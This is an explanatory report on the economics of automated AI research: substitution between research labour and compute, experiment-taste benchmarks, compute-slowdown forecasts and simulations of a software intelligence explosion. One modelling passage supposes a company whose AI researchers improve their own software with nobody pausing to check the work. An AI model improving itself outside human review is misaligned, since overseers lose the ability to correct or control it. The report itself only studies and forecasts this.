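Part of Davidson's case is that the studies typically observe labour-to-capital ratios that differ by a factor of about two, while automated research could raise the ratio by many orders of magnitude. Most of the studies also measure the effect over short periods, and estimates of *σ* are higher over longer ones. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because firms invent new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory may take years to reorganise, but Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers might reorganise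 their own work in days or weeks.

He also gives reasons to expect a higher *σ* in AI research. The economic studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, eight AI researchers gave a median estimate that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. There may also be several routes to better AI, such as better use of existing models, and a lab can choose whichever depends least on large experiments.

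Davidson's most important reply is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and better software doesn't increase the number of those. Davidson responds that researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller runs. He adds that for a decade the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet software progress has not slowed. A commenter on the note pointed out that a single lab can keep its own number of these experiments steady by spending more, which makes this evidence weaker than it seems.

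Davidson's preferred range, with *ρ* between −0.2 and 0, rests largely on his judgement that a ceiling below 10x is implausible and one below 30x somewhat implausible. He based this on what abundant labour could do, such as designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and optimising every part of the software. This is informed judgement about the quantity in dispute. He also says that the difference between −0.2 and 0 matters little until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. In the table above, however, the results for the two values already differ threefold at 1,000 times the labour.

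### The abacus and the slow companies

Ryan Greenblatt objected to the formula itself in the comments on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Suppose an AI company had today's staff, but its only compute was one person with an abacus. Using the formula with *ρ* = −0.4, it could conclude that even modern chips would speed up its progress only about fourfold (5.7x by the formula). That would obviously be wrong, as would the same conclusion about hiring more researchers at a company with today's chips and a single, very slow researcher.

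Greenblatt's historical argument is stronger. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning era, the compute available for experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude. Research labour grew by perhaps two, after allowing for quality and duplicated work. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become a hard bottleneck long ago and extra chips should be nearly worthless, but labs still want more of both.

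Davidson defended the starting point, saying that equal weights are meant for a company to which more staff and more chips are about equally valuable. High salaries and the demand for chips suggest that today's labs are roughly in that position. Equal weights would not suit a company whose only computer was an abacus, because another researcher would be worth almost nothing to it. But the ceiling depends heavily on the weights. At *ρ* = −0.4, it is 15.6x if compute has a weight of one third and only 2.8x if the weight is two thirds (own arithmetic). Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute's weight at about two thirds, based on their guess at how labs divide research spending between compute and staff.

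Davidson accepted the historical argument against the simple formula and became more confident that *ρ* was above −0.2. But he thought the argument was much weaker if *K* stands for the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number has changed little over the decade. The disagreement therefore moved from the shape of the function to what researchers need compute for.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of labour and time. They measure compute in years of use of an H100, a common AI chip.

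| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Research staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | Today's mix | All world-class |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

AutomatedCorp represents a lab with 200,000 AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people, so each calendar year gives them 50 years to think. The comparison excludes any advantage from running a single training job for decades. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. He argues that if losing that much labour makes research at least ten times slower, gaining a similar amount should make it about ten times faster. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp's research would be 20 times faster.

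The argument depends on the two steps being roughly symmetrical, and Greenblatt and Lifland list reasons why they might not be. Extra staff get in each other's way more as a company grows, which is why AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff while SlowCorp has a fifth as many as NormalCorp. SlowCorp's week may also be too short to start a project properly. And labs may already have the mix of staff and chips that suits them best, in which case losing labour would hurt more than gaining it would help. Similarly, a farmer would lose far more wheat from having a hundredth of the usual water than they would gain from having a hundred times as much.

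Greenblatt doubts that this last point matters much, because AI researchers have worked with amounts of compute that differ by more than seven orders of magnitude. He also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have the same chips. Human researchers would look to them much as AutomatedCorp looks to us, and the aliens might wrongly conclude that thinking faster would hardly help. Davidson said a similar example was probably the strongest argument against the version based on near-frontier experiments, though not a decisive one. Someone who holds that version can insist that the aliens would have no use for more compute.

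No company like SlowCorp exists, so the tenfold slowdown is a guess. Part of it may also arise because researchers developed their methods for projects longer than a week, and fixing that would not help AutomatedCorp. The 20x guess is also hard to reconcile with low values of *σ*. With Greenblatt's allowance for crowding, AutomatedCorp has about 160 times NormalCorp's effective labour, before any difference in quality. At equal weights, this gives 13x under Cobb-Douglas, 6.8x at *ρ* = −0.2 and 4.2x at *ρ* = −0.4. To reach 20x at *ρ* = −0.2, effective labour would have to be about 100,000 times NormalCorp's (own arithmetic). Greenblatt's guess therefore requires either that *σ* is close to 1 or higher, or that the quality of researchers matters far more than their number.

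### An estimate from AI companies' data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from AI companies instead of factories. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on the definition of *σ* in terms of prices. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company responds by using a great deal more compute per employee, the two inputs must be easy to substitute:

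*ln(K/L) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant*

In this baseline model, the estimate of *σ* was 2.58. With an elasticity that high, adding labour could speed up software progress without limit, even if compute stayed fixed. If labour and compute had equal weights, ten times the labour would make software progress 4.6 times as fast (own arithmetic).

Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must grow as frontier models do. They replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which they took to be proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of *σ* fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

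A simplified example shows why the two calculations disagree. Suppose wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and a company uses 100 times as much research compute per employee. If the calculation uses the total amount of research compute, the elasticity is ln 100 / ln 10, or 2. Now suppose the company's frontier training runs have also grown 100-fold. Each near-frontier experiment then costs ten times as much as before, and the company runs the same number per employee. If the calculation counts these experiments instead, the same behaviour gives an elasticity of 0, because the higher price has not changed the number run (own arithmetic).

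The data are not enough to tell which version is right, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year figures for research compute. They assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate depends entirely on how headcount changed with wages and chip prices. The one-third figure also conflicts with a later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would not bias *σ* if the true ratio were constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

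The baseline estimate falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. The second figure is below the threshold of 1, but the ceiling it implies would still be more than 250x at equal weights (own arithmetic). The near-frontier estimate stays around zero or below in almost every variant.

Other evidence is also mixed on whether researchers need large experiments. The MIT group could see the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grow with scale even in very small training runs. Small experiments can therefore reveal an improvement that depends on scale, at least when researchers know what to compare. But they would probably have missed the value of reasoning training.

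Ho and Whitfill proposed to settle the dispute by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. They also suggested testing how often algorithms that work in small runs also work in large ones. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, still called the 2025 estimates inconclusive and listed results from a randomised trial among the data they wanted from AI companies. As cheaper alternatives, they suggested using AI agents as the labour in such a trial, or asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

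### TasteVal: getting more from each experiment

The most direct evidence since then concerns the choice of experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI models can reach a given research result with less experiment compute than human experts. This ability, called experimental research taste, is defined so that doubling a researcher's taste has the same effect as doubling their experiment compute.

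The benchmark has eight unpublished tasks, including choosing training data, pre-training language models and making a model resistant to adversarial prompts. The model under test chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs them so that programming skill doesn't affect the score. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who had the same coding agent and budget but no AI help in designing experiments. The model is compared with the best human attempt at each task. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

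Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Among frontier models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of the final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models have mainly become much quicker at reaching results that experts also reach.

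Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions by AI models and found none with a component new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known techniques. The human experts invented nothing either, so the tasks may not require invention within 40 hours of computing.

The tasks are also easier to learn from than much frontier research, because researchers can use a quick and reliable score to see whether an idea worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop could be chance with so few tasks. TasteVal doesn't test the choice of research problems, which is harder to score because experts disagree. Anthropic built a separate test from pairs of AI safety research proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time.

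### Whether better experiments loosen the limit or shift it

In the CES formula, better taste multiplies *K* by a factor *q*, which raises the ceiling by the same factor and leaves *σ* unchanged. If a lab's experiments became 2.3 times as informative per unit of compute, the ceiling at *ρ* = −0.4 and equal weights would rise from 5.7x to 13x, and ten times the labour would make software progress 4.3 times as fast instead of 2.4. Even at *σ* = 0, progress would run 2.3 times as fast (own arithmetic). These figures assume that the TasteVal result carries over to a whole lab and that the lab's current choice of experiments is as good as the best expert attempts.

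In this sense, better choice of experiments shifts the limit, and a limit that keeps shifting may not matter much in practice. If *q* doubled every three months, it would grow 16x in a year, whereas Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3x a year in the total stock of AI chips. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that their trend would sustain an acceleration under most of the values Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, provided that AI directed every experiment in the lab and no money went to human researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the trend would sustain an acceleration only under the more favourable values.

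The trend is unlikely to continue at that rate for long. Even a researcher who wastes no experiments needs enough compute to run the smallest test that can answer the question. On TasteVal, that test fits on one chip. If frontier research needs tests near the size of a full training run, better taste can reduce the number of tests but not their size, and the gains will run out sooner.

To loosen the compute limit, AI researchers would have to replace experiments with thought. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by making Opus 5.0 think much longer while its experiments ran. It then needed 1.38 times less compute to reach the same results, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no benefit. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the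 experiment. The models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend they would not close 90% of it until October 2030, so models are learning to do without experiments much more slowly than they are learning to choose them.

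## What slower compute growth does to software: the time-horizon forecast of November 2025

The dispute over substitution was about labs that gain research labour while their chips stay the same. Forecasters also have to consider what happens if compute growth slows. In that case, the formula for total progress reduces only the training-compute term and treats software research as unaffected. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assumed instead that software research depends on compute and slows down with it.

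The paper forecasts METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that an AI agent completes in 50% of attempts. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

### The two equations

In the first equation, the time horizon *H* depends only on effective compute:

*H = F(A × T)*

The second equation describes how research improves software, with *K* standing for experiment compute:

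*dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> · K<sup>λ</sup>*

The exponent *λ* measures how much faster improvements arrive when a lab can run more experiments, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

*g<sub>A</sub> ∝ K<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>*

Suppose experiment compute grows at a steady rate *g<sub>K</sub>*. The top of the fraction then grows at *λ·g<sub>K</sub>* and the bottom at *β·g<sub>A</sub>*. If the top grows faster, software progress speeds up, which makes the bottom grow faster too. If the bottom grows faster, software progress slows down. The process settles where the two rates are equal:

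*g<sub>A</sub> = (λ/β) · g<sub>K</sub>*

In steady growth, then, software improves in proportion to the growth of experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that experiments and training take constant shares of a lab's research compute, so that both grow at the same rate *g*. Since the time horizon and compute had both grown at constant rates, *F* must be a power law in this model, with some exponent *γ*. The time horizon therefore grows at

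*g<sub>H</sub> = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g*

If *g* halves, so does the growth of the time horizon. The ratio *λ/β* also determines the software share, *s*. Ho and Whitfill estimate that the ratio is about 0.95 for OpenAI, which implies that *s* is 49% (own arithmetic).

### Why software slows down later than compute

If a lab's training compute, experiment compute and software efficiency all grow 4x a year, *s* is one half. Suppose the growth of all its compute then falls to 2x a year, which is half the old rate in logarithms. If software were independent of compute, total progress would continue at ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 0.75 of its old pace. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, progress runs at 0.75 of its old pace only at the moment of the slowdown.

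When compute growth first slows, the lab can still run as many experiments as the day before, and improvements are no harder to find, so software keeps improving at the old speed. A year later, the lab can run twice as many experiments instead of four times as many. Improvements have become harder to find almost as quickly as before, so the increase in experiments is no longer enough to maintain the old speed.

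| Period | Software gain per year, if independent | Total pace | Software gain per year, in the model | Total pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4x | 1.00 | 4x | 1.00 |
| First year | 4x | 0.75 | 3.0x | 0.65 |
| Second year | 4x | 0.75 | 2.3x | 0.56 |
| Third year | 4x | 0.75 | 2.1x | 0.52 |
| Long run | 4x | 0.75 | 2x | 0.50 |

These figures are this report's own calculations, with *λ* and *β* both set to 1 and the pace averaged over each year. The pace of software progress moves halfway to its new level in about seven months. With both exponents at 0.5, it would take 14 months. Whitfill and colleagues also estimate this half-life to be on the order of months, and they leave the transition out of their forecast. They also leave out the time a lab needs to turn new chips and methods into a finished model, which would lengthen the lag. The simple sum is therefore a fair guide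 to the first few months of a slowdown, but too optimistic for a forecast several years ahead.

### How well the data support the model

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size and training compute but were trained in nearly the same way. If the power law holds, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does.

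A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and for 95% after an adjustment for the fixed amount of text used to train the Llama models. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long (own arithmetic). The same slope implies software progress of 3.5x a year, but the confidence interval runs from about 1.9x to 37x.

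This test concerns only the first equation. The proportionality result depends on the second equation, and the fit within model families can't show whether experiment compute drives software research. The historical trends can't show this either, because staff and compute grew together as investment rose. The premise of constant growth has also become harder to defend since Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four capability metrics.

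### The forecast for OpenAI

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using tax filings and Epoch AI's data on spending. They left out the compute used to serve users, and converted dollars into computing operations with rough assumptions about which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how fully it used them. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates are close to a straight line with nearly the same slope as the time horizon.

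For the years to 2030, the time-horizon forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that spending then keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate and that computation per dollar keeps improving as before. On this path, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

An AI agent that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching the same reliability on week-long tasks would take about two years longer, and reaching 80% reliability on month-long tasks would take seven years longer. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months, a milestone five doublings after the change arrives almost three years late, and one ten doublings after it arrives almost six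 years late (own arithmetic).

The delays depend heavily on the assumption of a power law. The data level off somewhat at the top, so Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a curve on which additional compute brings ever smaller gains. With that curve, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. Because the fit uses only two model families, the size of the delay is much less certain than its direction. The researchers call the OpenAI scenario mainly illustrative.

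### What changes if AI does the research

The second equation leaves out labour. Whitfill and colleagues chose this partly because it simplifies the mathematics, and they acknowledge that it rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. Their forecast therefore applies only while compute, not labour, limits software research.

Adding human researchers makes little difference. In an appendix, they combine experiments and staff in a Cobb-Douglas function and calculate that halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. OpenAI's staff had grown only about 1.6x a year, so it contributed little to the trend. (The calculation gives labour a weight of 0.67, which is the weight Ho and Whitfill gave to compute. With the weights exchanged, the cut is about 47%, by own arithmetic.)

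AIs that do research could multiply much faster than human staff. Suppose labour and experiments have equal weights, *λ/β* is 1 and compute growth falls from 4x to 2x a year. Software would keep its old pace in the long run if research labour grew 3.2x a year instead of 1.6x. To keep total progress at its old pace, labour would have to grow about 13x a year, because software would also have to make up for the slower growth of training compute (own arithmetic). If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, even 13x growth would not be enough for long.

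Better software also makes AI systems better at research, an effect that human staff growth doesn't capture. Cunningham and colleagues add this feedback loop to a similar equation. A 1% gain in software efficiency changes the rate of improvement, *dA/dt*, by 1 − *β* percent directly, and raises it by a further *φ* percent by making AI systems better at research.

If *φ* is smaller than *β*, growth can still settle at a steady rate. Once agents do nearly all the research, that rate is again proportional to compute growth, because agents also run on chips, but each increase in compute improves software more than before (this report's calculation, assuming constant exponents). Automation would then reduce the effect of a compute slowdown on software mainly while agents are taking over from people. If *φ* is larger than *β*, software accelerates even without new chips, and the forecast delays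 no longer apply.

### How fast compute is growing in late 2026

The model requires the growth of a lab's own research compute, but the most recent estimates cover AI chips worldwide. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

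The total computing capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6x in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI measures this capacity by how many 8-bit operations the chips can perform at their peak, and its *AI Chip Sales* explains that major labs now widely use 8-bit formats in training. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6x over the same year.

The agent figure is higher because running agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language report on the estimate, describes the underlying workload, in which each request adds about 1,000 new tokens (fragments of text) to a stored context of 262,000. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, a much larger advantage than in peak operations. The figure describes potential capacity, and in a test with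 the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half of what Epoch AI's formula predicted. Growth will probably slow, because the next chip, Nvidia's VR200, offers a gain of only about 2.2x per chip.

| Measure | Growth per year | Role of compute it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | Future supply for all three |
| Peak capacity of all chips sold to date | 2.6x | Mainly training and experiments |
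| Capacity of the same chips to run agents | 4.6x | Inference, including AI researchers |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2023–2025 | about 4x | All three combined |
| Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 | about 5x | Training |

The last row comes from Epoch AI, and the OpenAI figure comes from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's compute rose about 17-fold in two years, but the share going to research and training fell to about half in 2025. The compute that enters the time-horizon model therefore grew more slowly than the total. Spending is still rising quickly. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put spending growth at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI.

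Labs' compute can grow faster than the world's only if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, their share would reach about 80% within five years. After that, their growth would have to slow towards the world's rate. If a lab's compute growth drops from 4x to 2.6x a year, with *s* at one half, total progress falls to 0.84 of its old pace under the simple sum and, in the long run, to 0.69 under the time-horizon model (own arithmetic).

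Compute growth could slow earlier because larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year between planning and deployment, as labs go from renting chips to building data centres and eventually need new chip factories. It adds that labs could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. If labs took those chips from experiments, software progress would slow only after the lag described above, while training runs still seemed on trend.

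The capacity to run agents grew 4.6x in one year, while peak computing power grew 2.6x. Agent capacity therefore rose about 1.8x relative to peak computing power (own arithmetic), even before any improvement in the agents themselves. This matters for the assumption about labour, because the world's chips can support more and more AI researchers for each experiment they can run.

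## Acceleration with a fixed stock of chips: the models of Forethought and Karthik Tadepalli

The time-horizon forecast makes software research depend on chips and leaves out the AI systems that might do the research. Models of a software intelligence explosion turn this around. The stock of chips stops growing, and AI researchers improve the software, which in turn makes them better or more numerous. Training compute then adds nothing further, so the formula for total progress loses its second term:

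*total progress speedup = s·m*

If *s* is one half, software has to improve twice as fast as before just to keep total progress at its old pace. To speed up total progress, automated research has to raise *m* above two and keep it there while improvements get harder to find.

### Returns to software research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the feedback with an imaginary lab whose chips can run one AI researcher. The researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 papers and 18 papers, they last 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take only 3 papers and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months and 1.1 months. If that pattern continued and nothing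 else limited it, efficiency would become infinite eight months after the start.

Progress accelerates if each doubling of software needs less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down if it needs more. Eth and Davidson express this as the returns to software research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress therefore accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. In the imaginary lab, *r* is 0.63 in the fizzle and 1.71 in the explosion (own arithmetic). Software progress here includes improvements in capability as well as cost. An improvement counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as having twice as many AI researchers would.

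Software can improve quickly even in a fizzle. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software improves about 30-fold in ten months.

Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing past growth in software efficiency with growth in the research effort behind it. Epoch AI's central estimates run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, with 1.4 for image recognition. Forethought put *r* for AI software at roughly 1 to 4, after allowing for post-training and new capabilities. It lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for constant hardware, because growing compute had helped past researchers run more and larger experiments.

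### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate an AI company that has just automated all of its research. In place of each human researcher it has 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so its research labour is 900 times as large. From then on its chips stay the same, and nobody pauses the work to check it. Labour grows in proportion to software, and software grows at the rate

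*g<sub>A</sub> ∝ L<sup>p</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>, with L ∝ A*

The exponent *p* measures how strongly the pace of research responds to labour, and *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Substituting *A* for *L* gives *g<sub>A</sub>* ∝ *A*<sup>*p*−*β*</sup>, so progress accelerates if *r*, the ratio *p*/*β*, exceeds one. The median values are 0.3 for *p* and 0.25 for *β*, which makes *r* 1.2. The exponent *p* is well below one because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and experiments matter as much as labour.

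| Quantity | Range | Median | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2x–32x | 8x | Surveys of AI researchers and a simple formula |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 | Image recognition data with five adjustments |
| Possible improvement before software reaches its limits | 10<sup>6</sup>–10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>11</sup> | Comparison with human learning |

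Davidson and Houlden drew their estimate of the initial speedup partly from a survey in which five AI researchers guessed how much faster such a workforce would make total progress. The answers ranged from 2x to 20x and averaged 5x, which Davidson and Houlden convert to 10x for software. When the researchers estimated each source of speedup separately, their figures were much higher, equivalent to 28x. A Cobb-Douglas calculation gives 15x, by multiplying a gain of 5.5x from faster thinking by 2.8x from greater numbers. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8x to be cautious, since weaker AI systems may already have found the easier improvements by then. The Cobb-Douglas calculation and the simulation assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, though the researchers' guesses do not. If *ρ* were −0.4, even the initial speedup could not exceed the ceiling of 5.7x, which is below the 8x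 median.

The estimate of *r* starts from the 1.4 for image recognition, which is the only measured figure in the calculation. Davidson and Houlden double it because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raise it to 4 for improvements in post-training. They cut it to 3 because the number of experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer be inventing methods for ever larger training runs. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse before research is fully automated. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps would end at 0.6, and without the two cuts for fixed compute they would end at 2.8 (own arithmetic).

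The distance to the limits of software is the least certain of the three. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the company trained its AI researchers with 10<sup>28</sup> operations, about 10,000 times what a human brain performs in 30 years of learning. They therefore estimate that matching the efficiency of human learning would be a gain of two to six orders of magnitude. They add another four to ten because people learn from little data, much of it irrelevant to their work, and because the brain evolved under physical constraints that software doesn't have. The largest historical gain in training efficiency they found was a factor of 100 over three years.

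They ran many simulations, each with values drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60% of the simulations, software alone produced at least three years of total AI progress within one year, and in about 40% it did so within four months. In about 20%, it produced at least ten years of progress within one year.

In a typical case, using the median values, nearly all of the speedup comes from the initial jump when research is automated, and the feedback loop does not sustain that speed for even a year. Davidson and Houlden assume that software, measured by its usefulness for research, recently doubled every three months. An eightfold speedup shortens this to 11 days, and with *r* at 1.2, the next doubling is 3.4% shorter. If *r* never fell, even this slight acceleration would lead to infinite efficiency within 11 months. In the simulation, *r* falls towards zero as software approaches its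 limits, so the pace peaks at about 16% above its initial level and then declines. The first year brings 26 doublings, compared with 32 at a constant eightfold pace. Those 26 doublings equal 6.5 years of software progress at the earlier pace, or a little over three years of total progress (own arithmetic, with the limit 44 doublings away).

The figure of 44 doublings assumes four doublings for each year of distance to the limit, which is the conversion Davidson and Houlden describe. With that conversion, even the most distant limit they consider would allow only eight years of total progress, yet 18% of their simulations reach ten years. Their code presumably uses more doublings per year of distance. With eight, the median case gives about 35 doublings in the first year, or 4.4 years of total progress (own arithmetic).

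Davidson and Houlden also tested two of their simplifications. Shortening training runs as progress speeds up, so that new models arrive in time, hardly changes the results. Letting AI speed up research gradually over five years before full automation raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, probably because this version starts with a higher *r* and more distant limits. The model doesn't describe how AI researchers would find improvements, and it doesn't account for a new paradigm or for the current one running out of improvements. It also leaves out any growth in chips after automation, which would add to progress.

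### From years of software progress to years of total progress

A year of total progress is the amount that software and compute together used to produce in a year. When the stock of chips is fixed, all of that progress has to come from software. If software supplied half of past progress, three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

In the earlier example, software efficiency and training compute each grew 4x a year, so three years at the old pace multiplied effective compute by 16<sup>3</sup>, or 4,096. Software alone would need six years' worth of progress at its old pace to match that, since 4<sup>6</sup> is also 4,096 (own arithmetic).

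The table shows how many years' worth of software progress a company would have to make in a single year (own arithmetic).

| Total progress in one year | *s* = 0.35 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, chips fixed | 8.6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 3 years, training compute on its old trend | 6.7 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 years, chips fixed | 28.6 | 20 | 15 |
| 10 years, training compute on its old trend | 26.7 | 19 | 14.5 |

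Davidson and Houlden assume that *s* is one half. If *s* were 0.35, their six years of software progress would amount to only 2.1 years of total progress, and if it were two thirds, they would amount to four years. One year of ordinary growth in training compute makes a threefold acceleration noticeably easier to reach, but makes little difference to a tenfold one.

Forecasters also disagree about how much effective compute a year of progress represents. Davidson and Houlden use a factor of 10, while Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, uses about 15. A millionfold increase is therefore six years of progress by the first estimate and about five by the second. Both estimates refer to ordinary years, in which staff and compute keep growing as they have in the past.

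Greenblatt roughly estimates that once AI systems match the best human researchers, each tenfold gain in effective compute might allow a company to run three times as many copies, make each 1.25 times as fast, and raise each copy's ability by about 1.2 standard deviations, as measured among people in the same profession. The last figure comes partly from exams that people also take. GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored about one standard deviation higher on them. Comparisons with human brain size suggest that the gain in ability could be several times larger.

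By this translation, three years of total progress on Davidson and Houlden's scale would give a company 27 times as many AI researchers, each thinking twice as fast and 3.6 standard deviations more able. That gain in ability is the gap between a median professional and the best of about 6,000 (own arithmetic). Greenblatt's median forecast for the first year after full automation is a millionfold software gain, which would turn 20,000 AI researchers working at 50 times human speed into 20 million working at 200 times human speed. Redwood Research presents all this as speculative and adds that ability far beyond the human range may bring little further benefit in some fields.

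### Tadepalli's two conditions

Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into an equivalent number of researchers. Taken literally, this means that enough weak researchers can do anything a brilliant one can. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli avoids this implication by dividing AI research into many tasks, all of which a lab needs. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research output AI produces per unit of inference compute on those tasks. In the model, the stock of inference compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

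If AI becomes more efficient but can't do any new tasks, the tasks that still need people limit how much research a lab can produce. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, a lab whose AI can do half the tasks can produce at most 5.9 times the research its human staff would produce alone, however cheap AI labour becomes. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times (own arithmetic from Tadepalli's formula).

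If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the lab has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Suppose it has 1,000 human researchers and enough inference compute for the equivalent of 4,000 more. Its output can never exceed five times that of the human staff, even if AI can do almost everything. Efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers, much as population growth increases the number of human ones. Without these gains, research eventually slows down as ideas get harder to find.

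A self-sustaining explosion therefore needs both conditions:

*r<sub>E</sub> = g<sub>E</sub> / g<sub>R</sub> > 1*

*r<sub>C</sub> = g<sub>C</sub> / ((1 − σ)·g<sub>R</sub>) > 1*

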